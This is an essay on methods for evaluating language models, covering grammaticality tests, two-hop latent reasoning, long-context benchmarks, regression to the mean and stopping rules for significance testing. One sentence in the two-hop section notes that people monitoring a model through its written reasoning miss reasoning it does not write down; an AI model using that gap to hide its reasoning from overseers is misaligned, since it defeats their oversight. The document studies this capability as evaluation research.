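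This is a good defence of minimal pairs, but it implies that probability alone cannot show whether a single sentence is grammatical. The model may still contain the information needed to judge this. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a network's internal activity. The probe beat probability comparisons on both single sentences and pairs, and a probe trained on English also worked on other languages. Because the researchers trained the probe to find grammaticality, its success shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

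A more basic objection is that a model that cannot answer a plain question lacks something important, whatever probabilities it assigns to sentences. Dentella and colleagues expect anyone who has learned a rule both to follow it and to recognise when a sentence breaks it. For many purposes they are right. A proofreading program that misses five errors in six is useless, for example. A theory of human speakers also has to explain their ability to make these judgements.

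But failing to answer is weak evidence that a model has not learned the rule. Dentella and colleagues note that people with little formal schooling may find it hard to reflect on their language, and that researchers therefore often tell participants to judge sentences by how they themselves speak. Adapting the question to the participant in this way is good practice for models too.

### Nested sentences and equal instructions

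Unequal instructions also affected a comparison of how people and models handle nested sentences, described in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026). In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested seven models, five of them variants of GPT-2, on whether a verb agreed with its subject. In "The keys that the man holds are for his car", the model has to prefer "holds" to "hold", and the models were almost perfect. When the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would give, which means that something in the longer sentences drew the models towards the wrong form. People generally do better on such sentences.

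Andrew Lampinen noticed that people in these grammar experiments receive instructions before they start, but the models had received no indication that they were taking a grammar test. He put two example sentences before each test item and tested two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller version did at least as well as people and surpassed them on the more complex sentences. The larger version beat people on almost every structure, and both versions improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen argued that the two-example comparison still favored people, because two examples contain less information than the instructions people received.

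Chinchilla was newer and much larger than GPT-2, so the difference between the two studies' scores cannot all be attributed to the examples. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence of their effect, since the models stayed the same.

Two example sentences cannot teach a model English agreement from scratch, but they could suggest a shortcut to the answer, such as copying the order of singular and plural verbs. An evaluator can check for this by using examples with shallower nesting than the test sentences, so that copying the pattern would give wrong answers. People may also learn from their instructions, so models and people should get comparable help.

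*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) extended the comparison from verb forms to meaning by giving people and models the same comprehension questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence, including "The boy that the cat the dog scared liked laughed". It also cites a 2025 study by Hardt in which models performed almost perfectly on centre-embedded sentences once they were given examples.

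*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models with 9,720 questions about 360 centre-embedded sentences. Accuracy still fell as the nesting deepened from one level to six. The accuracy gap between plausible sentences and implausible ones with the same grammar also widened, which suggests that the models increasingly relied on what usually happens in the world. This result is compatible with Lampinen's, because working out who did what to whom requires more than choosing between "hold" and "holds".

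### Larger models do better when asked

Studies of newer models confirm that asking is harder for small ones. They also show that comparing probabilities is not always the better test.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, using eight wordings of the question. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when scored on the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences in each pair. Models with 70 billion or more did better when asked the question directly.

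The two methods agreed less than their high accuracy would suggest. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If each method were right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from how well they predicted those of very similar models. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that a model draws on different knowledge when it answers questions about sentences than when it produces them. If so, comparing probabilities removes a burden from the test but also measures something partly different.

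In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found a case where the probabilities themselves were misleading. He tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

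Every model beat chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of paired sentences, and the small models did worse when he asked them to choose between the two. But the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked, and the best reached 95.3%. He attributes this to models seldom adding bold or capitals without a request, which makes both sentences improbable for a reason unrelated to the rule. To test this, he replaced the usual emphasis with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell further for probabilities than for choices, as he had predicted. As a negative control, he removed the context that made one sentence better. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so his pairs contained a small bias, but it was far too small to explain the main results.

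These 2026 models still did poorly on yes-or-no questions about single sentences, the format Dentella and colleagues had used. Scores were close to chance with the random symbols. A general bias towards yes cannot be the cause, because Pasternak's scoring cancels it by comparing a model's answers for good sentences with its answers for bad ones. He tried only two wordings and acknowledges that better ones might help.

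None of the 17 models had more than 35 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. Companies do not release the probabilities for most of those systems, so researchers have to question the models directly instead of comparing probabilities. That makes it important to include a few questions in the same format that are as easy as one about "Red is new door the".

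## Studies that measured the simple case first

An easy question in the same format as the hard ones is useful only if researchers decide how the answer will affect their conclusions. Some researchers score a model on a combined task only where it has passed each part. Others compare its scores on the hard and easy versions, or supply everything the task needs except the skill under test. Each approach rules out some other explanation for a failure, but checking question by question can make a model seem to fail when nothing has changed.

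### Two facts in one question

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question. The answer depends on two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. A model can write out both steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Researchers also want to know whether it can answer without writing them out, because people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning will miss any reasoning it doesn't write down.

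A model may fail a two-hop question only because it does not know one of the facts involved, such as whom Lennon married. Press and colleagues therefore introduced the compositionality gap, which measures how often a model fails two-hop questions even though it knows both single facts, as *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) explains. Suppose a model knows both facts for 400 of 1,000 questions and answers 160 of those 400 correctly, which is a gap of 60%. If it failed the other 600 questions, it would score only 16% overall, but much of that failure would come from not knowing the facts.

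Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, applied this check to real-world facts. They drew 1,500 questions for each model and counted only those for which the model had answered both single-fact questions correctly. They also dropped questions that the model could answer with part of the question removed. For example, a model that can name the founder in "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" without seeing the band's name doesn't need two hops. Models did much better with written reasoning than without it.

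Even correct answers were ambiguous, because a model might have read the full answer in one place. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in training. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, which a model could get right just by associating her with the United States.

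Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 sets of these facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 sets, the training text also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They held out the two-hop questions for the other 243 sets as the test.

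The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but scored at chance when they could not. The recall check was weak by itself because it repeated questions from training, so the models could have memorized the wording. The written-reasoning condition was a better baseline check because the models had to recall both facts to answer a question they had never seen.

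The researchers also guarded against a floor effect by examining the probability that two of the models gave to the correct answers, because a model could be making some progress without yet choosing the right city. The correct answers were no more probable than the same answers shuffled among the questions. This measure can detect weak effects, as a later test showed. The training text in that test put facts about ten other couples between the two relevant facts. Accuracy was at chance, but the correct answers were still more probable than shuffled ones.

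Two attempts to help the model also failed. One forced it to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, and the other trained it to represent the linking person (Hay, in the example) partway through its computation. From the results so far, a reader could reasonably have concluded that language models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate step.

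In the next experiments, however, Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, it correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts, roughly 65% of those about the real facts, and roughly 20% of the two-hop questions.

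The single-fact scores are also the right baseline for judging that 20%. Even if the model had combined facts perfectly, it would have scored only about 65%, because it did not know the facts needed for the other questions. Its actual score was a little under a third of that maximum.

The baseline check correctly ruled out missing facts as the cause of the earlier failure, but it could not show that fully invented facts were a fair test. Balesni and colleagues do not know why one real fact makes such a difference.

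Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that models that got 97% of single facts right still failed to combine them. They compared people who had appeared in two-hop contexts during pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, with people who had not. Training on such contexts helped models answer new questions about the first group but never about the second, so they suggest that this exposure is necessary. The Scala result complicates their claim, because the fictional person had never appeared in any such context. Scala's own appearance in such contexts may be enough, but neither study tested this.

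### Ladders of difficulty

Another way to check the parts is to lengthen a question one link at a time. In September 2026, the blog post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tested two OpenAI models this way. Its question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question identifies that city less directly than the last.

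| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The models were instructed to answer at once, and the company's software reported no reasoning tokens. Astra's perfect score on the Belgrade version shows that it could do everything from the airport onwards, so its failures on the longer versions come from the added links. Sol scored only 30% on the Belgrade version. Its near-zero scores on the longer versions are weak evidence about the added links, because it usually failed the part that all the versions share.

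With 50 samples each, the drop from 70% to 62% could easily be chance, but the drop from 62% to 20% is too large for that. But repeated samples of one question don't show how a model handles questions of that length in general. The author wrote 24 prompts and chose the most instructive ones for the table, which may make the contrast between the models look clearer than it is.

Nanda's *nocot-bench* (2026) is a more systematic ladder. It tests models without a chain of thought on tasks such as arithmetic, sudoku and shortest paths, and divides them into 76 levels of difficulty, or rungs. Each rung has a difficulty, b, and a floor, c, which is an estimate of what a model could score without the skill. One number for each model, its ability θ, then predicts its chance of a correct answer on every rung:

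P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The published index is 100 + 14.43θ. An extra ten points doubles the odds that a model solves a given rung, leaving aside lucky guesses. The table below applies the formula to five rungs, using the difficulties and floors in *The NCRI domains*, the benchmark's guide to its tasks. In the number-chain task, the model starts with a number and applies rules such as "if it is even, halve it; if it is odd, add 5".

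| Rung | Floor | Expected score at index 100 | Expected score at index 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 1–2 operations | 5% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Number chain, 2–3 steps | 14% | 50% | 96% |
| Arithmetic, 8–12 operations | 8% | 11% | 49% |
| Number chain, 6–8 steps | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Number chain, 12 steps | 10% | 10% | 22% |

A model that scores 29% on chains of six to eight steps has shown no ability to follow them, because always giving the most common answer would score the same. On the 12-step rung, where this floor is lower, a score of 22% would suggest some ability. Without the declared floors, a reader would probably think 29% was the better result. The easy rungs serve as the baseline check, since a model that cannot add two numbers in this format should not be judged on twelve operations.

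The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. The fitted difficulty is 3.68 for arithmetic with 8–12 operations but 3.21 for expressions with 26, so the longer expressions were rated easier. This may be partly due to chance, because the two sets have only 12 and 20 questions.

The benchmark also excludes rungs that are too hard to be informative. Nanda built 24 candidates above the original range and kept the 12 on which at least two models scored significantly above the rung's floor. On the 12-step chain, which has 20 questions and a floor of 10%, a model needs at least five correct answers. A model guessing at the floor rate would get that many about 4% of the time.

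This rule is easy to satisfy by chance when many models attempt the task. Nanda gave the hard rungs to 35 models, and if all of them guessed independently and were right at the floor rate, at least two would pass about 45% of the time. The floor probably overstates how often guessing succeeds. Answers run from 1 to 20, so random guesses would be right about 5% of the time, and the chance of two passes would be below 1%. The rule is therefore adequate only if models spread their guesses across the range instead of settling on the most common answer.

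*nocot-bench* counts an answer with visible reasoning as wrong but treats a connection error or a cut-off reply as missing. *JMed48k*, by contrast, counted software errors against the model. Nanda recommends giving two scores, one that marks invalid replies wrong and one that excludes them, so that readers can see how much those replies change the result. *nocot-bench* also keeps its tests of obscure facts out of the index, because recalling a fact is different from reasoning with it.

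### Long inputs scored against short ones

Companies advertise how much text a model can accept, but a model may not use a long document well. If it fails to answer a question about a 32,000-token document, the length may be the cause, or the model may have been unable to answer even if the text were a single page. Testers can distinguish these causes by first asking the same kind of question about a short text.

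*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests models on inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with tasks such as finding planted facts and tracing chains of variables. It counts a length as effective if the model scores at least 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 scored 96.6% at 4,000 tokens, 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000, so its effective length was 64,000 tokens, half the length OpenAI advertised.

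This threshold is the same for every model, so it mixes a model's basic ability at the task with the effect of longer inputs. A model that scores 80% at every length has no effective length, even though longer inputs don't lower its score.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar separately for each model. Its effective length is the longest input at which the model keeps at least 85% of its own base score:

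Effective length = the largest L for which score(L) ≥ 0.85 × base score

The questions also share few words with the facts that answer them, so a model cannot rely on matching text. In one document, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden, so the short version is an important check of that knowledge.

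GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3%, so its bar was 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, so its effective length was 8,000 tokens, compared with an advertised 128,000. At 32,000 tokens it scored 69.7%, and 11 of the 13 models had lost more than half of their base score. AI companies have released much stronger models since, so the exact lengths are mostly of historical interest.

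A disadvantage of a relative bar is that a low base score makes it easier to pass. Llama 3.3 70B had a base of 97.3% and scored 81.5% at 4,000 tokens, just below its bar of 82.7%, so its effective length was 2,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower at 4,000 tokens, 77.6%, but its effective length was 4,000 because its base of 87.6% set a bar of only 74.5%. Claude's score fell less as the text grew, but Llama was still the better choice for a 4,000-token document.

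A model with a base score of 10% would pass at any length where it scored 8.5%. Researchers who use this formula therefore need a minimum base score, and should subtract the score expected from guessing if it is substantial. Publishing the base score beside the effective length, as *NoLiMa* does, lets readers judge both.

### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

A model can fail a long task because it lacks a fact, makes a bad plan or makes mistakes while carrying out a good one. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, even a model given the algorithm still had to work out each move from it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a simpler task to isolate execution.

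The researchers' prompt gives the model a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At each turn, they name one or more words, and the model looks up the numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge, since the dictionary is in the prompt, and no planning, since the researchers choose the words. All but the smallest models got the first step right essentially every time. Their accuracy fell quickly over later turns, and even Qwen3-32B, the best of the initial group, was below 50% within 15 turns.

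How accurate does a first step have to be before a later fall is surprising? As with the Hanoi moves, a model with a constant accuracy of p per step completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length at which it fails half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues use this relationship to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can let a model finish much longer tasks.

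The relationship also means that a baseline check for a long task needs many trials. A model that gets 100 out of 100 first steps right could still have a true error rate of 3%, which alone would lower its chance of getting every step right to 50% after about 23 steps. Reaching 50% after 15 steps would take an error rate of about 4.5%, and a model with that rate would get 100 out of 100 only 1% of the time. A perfect score on 100 trials is therefore good evidence that a constant error rate doesn't explain a fall to 50% within 15 steps, but not if the fall takes 25 steps.

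Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether the error rate changes. They edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at a later turn. Even large models made more new errors when the record contained more wrong totals. Small random slips at a fixed rate fit the Hanoi results well but would not produce this pattern. Models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, and a reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

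This design isolates execution failures better than the rest, because the researchers removed the other demands instead of only checking for them. But it measures a narrow skill. A model that can add a thousand numbers may still plan badly, and real projects rarely come with a complete plan.

### When screening creates a failure

Unlike the long-input tests, two-hop studies check each question separately and keep only those that the model passed. This introduces a statistical problem, although it seems more careful than comparing averages.

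Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question in a set correctly. A researcher asks 1,000 questions once and keeps the 600 it got right. Its score on these is 100% by construction. She then asks the same 600 questions again without changing anything, and the model gets about 360 right, or 60%. If she had added a distracting paragraph before the second run, she might have attributed the 40-point drop to the paragraph.

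Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The first run selected questions on which the model was lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the second. The size of the artefact depends on how the model's ability varies between questions. In each row below, the model scores 60% on the first run.

| Chance of a correct answer | Score when the kept questions are repeated | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|
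| 60% on every question | 60% | 40 points |
| 100% on half the questions, 20% on the other half | 87% | 13 points |
| 100% on six in ten questions, 0% on the rest | 100% | None |

If p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, the expected score on the repeat is the average of p² divided by the average of p. This is never lower than the average of p, so the artefact can be no larger than the share of questions the model failed on the first run. That limit is 5 percentage points for a model that passes 95% of the simple questions and 70 for one that passes 30%.

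The remedy is to run the simple condition a second time, independently, on the questions that passed the first run, and to compare the hard condition with this second score. If the model in the first row scores 45% with the distracting paragraph and 60% on the second simple run, the paragraph lowered its score by 15 points, not 55. Using the second run to screen the questions again would recreate the problem, because the model's score on the remaining questions would again be 100% by construction. The model in the first row would still score 60% on those questions in a third run.

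The second run must be able to produce a different result. Balesni and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, so an identical question would normally get an identical answer. At that setting, luck comes from the question's wording, so a second run needs to phrase the question differently.

Their screening of real-world questions could have this problem. If a model recalls each fact that passed the screening in only 90% of new contexts, it will recall both facts in about 81%, assuming the two are independent, and will appear to fail at combining them in the other 19%. Balesni and colleagues' claim that the screening ensures that failures reflect reasoning rather than missing knowledge is therefore too strong. The comparison with written reasoning still largely supports their result, because the model has to recall the same facts when it answers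 the same two-hop question in writing.

### One baseline answer for twelve tests

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is a useful case for examining such a screen. The study tested whether ten models apply a concept the same way when producing something and when judging it. In one of the 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is right, adds "None of the above", and then answers the new question. It counts as consistent if it chooses "None of the above".

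Before scoring, the study applies four gates.

| Reason for excluding a case | Share excluded at that stage |
|---|---|
| The model names no single concept behind the question | 15.25% |
| The model gets the original multiple-choice question wrong, or grading fails | 13.00% |
| "None of the above" would make no sense | 25.17% |
| The model refuses to write the explanation the test asks for | 7.63% |

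This procedure has several strengths. Mancoridis and Hitzig chose the questions before any model saw them and did not replace the ones that failed, so they could not keep sampling until they found a convenient question. They published how often each gate excluded a case. They also warn that their results describe only the eligible cases, and that the gates may remove harder questions for some models than for others.

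The second gate can cause regression to the mean. The study grades each model's answer to the original question once and reuses the result in every test. A lucky answer can therefore admit a question to several tests at once, which makes the tests' errors correlated. The study does not describe a second run of the original questions.

The effect on the main results is probably small. Because 13% of cases were excluded for a wrong baseline answer, the artefact could be at most about 13 points on average, though it could be larger for a weaker model. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on the "None of the above" test after a correction for guessing, equivalent to choosing the intended option about 30% of the time. Luck on the original question cannot explain a score that low. Mancoridis and Hitzig report how often the two halves of a test agree, rather than subtracting these scores from a perfect baseline.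 The tests in which a model gives examples of a concept do not ask it to solve the original question again.

They repeated the consistency tests, running 200 cases five times each. On average, 92.3% of a case's runs matched its most common result. The most common of two results must account for at least three of five runs, and coin flips would average about 69%, so 92.3% is less impressive than it looks. This repetition measures the stability of the test after the gate, not of the gate itself, so it cannot replace a second run of the original questions.

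A more serious omission is a check that the models rewrote the questions correctly. If a model leaves one of the old options correct by mistake and then rightly chooses it, the test records an inconsistency. An automatic audit of 200 outputs checked whether the models had followed the formatting instructions, but by design it did not check whether the rewriting had worked. Mancoridis and Hitzig define consistency as agreement between the two halves, so a failed rewrite does count as an inconsistency under their definition. But another baseline check, in which a person confirms that "None of the above" is the right answer, is needed to tell whether the model failed to write the question or failed to answer it.

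## How a stopping rule works

Even with baseline checks, a researcher who gets a null result might keep adding data to the same test, or keep trying new configurations, until she gets a significant result. Statisticians worked out decades ago how much harm adding data this way can do. With AI models, trying new configurations is more tempting, because changing a prompt or a layer may take only minutes.

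### Adding data until the result is significant

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no effect. When there is no effect, a researcher who fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once will therefore still get a significant result, called a false positive, about 5% of the time.

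That figure no longer holds if she tests after 50 problems, finds nothing, adds 50 more and tests again. When there is no effect, the p-value rises and falls as data come in, and each test is another chance to find it below 0.05. *Error control*, a chapter of Lakens's online statistics textbook, describes a simulated experiment with no real effect. The p-value dipped below 0.05 at 83 participants per group and then rose again, so a researcher who stopped at 83 would have reported a false positive.

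*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate. In one case, a researcher tests a fair coin for bias after every flip and stops as soon as the result is significant at 5%. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, reproduces the paper's coin table by simulation. In the simulation, the false-positive rate is about 17% within 50 flips, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150.

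The rates are higher for continuous measurements, partly because the first few coin flips cannot give a significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the rates for equally spaced looks and the stricter threshold at each look that brings the overall rate back to 5%.

| Looks at the data | False-positive rate if each look uses 0.05 | Threshold per look that restores 5% |
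|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

With 100 looks the rate is 37%, and with 1,000 it is 53%. Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 100 looks in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* and got 37.6%. If the researcher can keep collecting data forever, the rate reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out.

Pocock's correction requires the researcher to decide in advance how many times she will look at the data. Pocock illustrates it with a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treating the data as though the organizers had planned five looks. At the fifth, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This would have been significant in a single planned test, but it missed the threshold of 0.0158 for five looks, and Pocock called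 the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

A newer method, the e-value, allows any number of looks at the data. It works like a gambler's stake. The researcher starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that there is no effect, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. To test whether a model beats 50% on yes-or-no questions, she could multiply the stake by 1.2 after each right answer and by 0.8 after each wrong one. If the model is guessing, the expected stake stays at 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every answer and stop when the stake reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the e-value method had a false-positive rate of 2.2% over 100 looks. However, she will usually need more data to detect a real effect than she would with one planned test.

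### Trying configurations until one works

Suppose the researcher with the train timetables wants to know whether she can improve a model's planning by altering its internal activity. She has recorded that activity while the model read careful and careless solutions, and subtracted the careless average from the careful one. She adds the resulting "careful" pattern to the activity at one layer while the model works on a problem. As a negative control, she runs the same problem with a random pattern of the same size. The model has 28 layers and she has written 4 prompts, so she could test 112 configurations.

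If the careful pattern does nothing special, a test at the 5% level avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. Two independent tests both avoid one with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and k tests with probability 0.95^k. Writing α for the level of each test, the chance of at least one false positive is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − α)^k

If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a 5% significance level is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. For 112 tests it is 99.7%, and an evaluator should expect five or six false positives.

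The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but tests on neighbouring layers are not. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on, so layer 15 receives nearly the same numbers as layer 14. A pattern that happens to help at layer 14 will probably help at layer 15 too. She also uses the same problems throughout, so a lucky set of problems can favour many configurations at once. If all 112 tests always gave the same result, they would amount to one test with a false-positive rate of 5%. Her true rate is between 5% and 99.7%, and she cannot calculate it from the formula. Repeated looks are also dependent, with a milder effect. Ten looks give a rate of 19% instead of the formula's 40% because each look includes all the data from the one before.

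This also means that a run of five neighbouring layers with significant results is much weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

The number k includes tests she would have run but did not need to. Suppose her first configuration gives p = 0.03 and she stops. If she would otherwise have gone on through nine more configurations, her procedure had a false-positive rate of up to 40%, even though she ran only one test. Readers cannot tell from her data whether she would have continued, and she may not know herself unless she decided beforehand what she would do after a null result.

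Researchers can choose a scoring rule as freely as they can choose a layer. *Error control* cites a review by Elson and colleagues of 130 publications that measured aggression by how loud and how long a blast of noise people chose to give a competitor. Those publications used 157 different ways to score the blasts.

### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to name one primary configuration before the experiment and base the main conclusion on it alone. The researcher might choose layer 14 because it is in the middle of the network, or because earlier work on a different model found an effect at a similar depth. She then runs one test at the 5% significance level, and the other 111 configurations cannot affect the main conclusion.

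She may reasonably worry about choosing badly, so she can also write down a closed list of alternatives in advance and correct for its length. The best-known correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with five alternatives each p-value must be 0.01 or lower. Holm's correction controls the chance of any false positive equally well and is never less powerful. She orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4, the third with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40, the first two pass (the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.0125) and the third fails against 0.0167. Bonferroni would have accepted only the first. Both corrections are valid however the tests are related, but they are too strict when the tests largely repeat one another.

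For a search through all 112 configurations, a permutation test on the best result is usually better because it takes account of how similar the configurations are. It works as follows:

1. She runs every configuration and records the largest gain of the careful pattern over the random one, say 8 percentage points.
2. For each problem she flips a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the labels "careful" and "random" on that problem's results, in all 112 configurations together.
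3. She finds the largest gain in the relabelled data, whichever configuration it comes from.
4. She repeats the relabelling 999 times and counts how often the largest gain is at least 8 points.

If that happens 60 times, the p-value is (60 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.061. The winning configuration might have had a p-value of 0.002 if tested alone, but a search of this size finds a gain at least that large about 6% of the time when the labels mean nothing. Swapping the labels in all configurations at once preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. The test is valid only if she repeats the whole search in every relabelling, including any choice of strength or scoring rule.

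The last safeguard is to confirm the winning configuration on untouched data. The researcher sets aside some of the problems at the start, uses the rest to pick a configuration, and tests it once on the reserved problems. She doesn't need to correct for the search, because the reserved problems played no part in it. She should expect the gain to shrink, for the same reason that a model's score falls when a researcher repeats the questions it passed. If she changes anything after seeing the reserved results, those problems are no longer untouched and she needs new ones.

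### When a study may conclude "no effect"

A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. With 20 problems, the test would probably miss a 15-point gain in accuracy from the careful pattern. To conclude that an effect is absent, or at least too small to matter, the researcher must first decide how large an effect would have to be to matter. She should choose this threshold, called the smallest effect of interest, before she sees the data, since afterwards she could pick a value that her results happen to exclude.

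An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects of size Δ or larger in either direction, where Δ is the smallest effect of interest. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2017) combines this test with the ordinary significance test. If the 95% confidence interval for the effect excludes zero, the result is positive. If it includes zero, the method compares a 90% interval with the range from −Δ to +Δ. The result is negative if the whole 90% interval falls inside that range, and inconclusive otherwise. The interval is 90% because the equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against an effect of +Δ or more and the other against an effect of −Δ or less.

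With Δ at 10 points, an interval from −3 to 5 would support the conclusion that the careful pattern does not make a difference that large. An interval from −8 to 14 would be inconclusive. The interval also matters when the result is positive, because an interval from 1 to 4 points would show a real effect that is too small to be important.

A simpler calculation is enough when a model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound of a one-sided 95% interval:

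p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a success | Highest success rate still compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in eight. The bound applies only to independent trials like the ones in the test. A hundred attempts at one problem are weak evidence of how the model would do on other problems, and a hundred failures with a poor prompt are weak evidence of how it would do with a good one.

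Researchers can also plan to stop early for futility, when a positive result has become very unlikely. For example, the researcher might plan to stop halfway if the careful pattern is doing no better than the random one. If she keeps her final threshold unchanged, this rule cannot raise the false-positive rate, because it only removes chances to get a significant result. Some designs relax the final threshold in return. *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) calls such a futility rule binding. Ignoring a binding rule and carrying on leads to too many false positives. Stopping for futility saves effort but does not establish that an effect is absent, because half the data gives a wider interval, which may well include effects that matter.

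If the aim is to measure how well a model performs, it is better to stop when the estimate is precise enough. Unlike stopping at a significant result, this does not require a particular conclusion. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released for this purpose. After each batch of answers, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the model's true score with 97% probability if the statistical assumptions are right. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. A width of 0.05 means a precision of about 2.5 percentage points either way. The tool applies this rule both to repeated attempts at each question and to the whole set of questions, and it also stops if the interval has nearly stopped shrinking.

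Rare successes are a danger for any such rule. By the zero-success formula, adjusted to 97%, 69 straight failures are enough to bring the upper bound below 5%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an even chance of failing 69 times in a row. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. In effect the interval must be narrower than one point, which by the same formula takes about 349 failures. The 1% model would fail that many times in a row only 3% of the time. (The tool's own calculations are more complicated, so these numbers are only a guide.)

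Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with three levels of performance. He ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials planned for each setting and recorded where the tool would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. In an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02, the pooled difference was 0.0003, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.003, so stopping early made no meaningful difference overall. Three of the nine settings were inconclusive by themselves.

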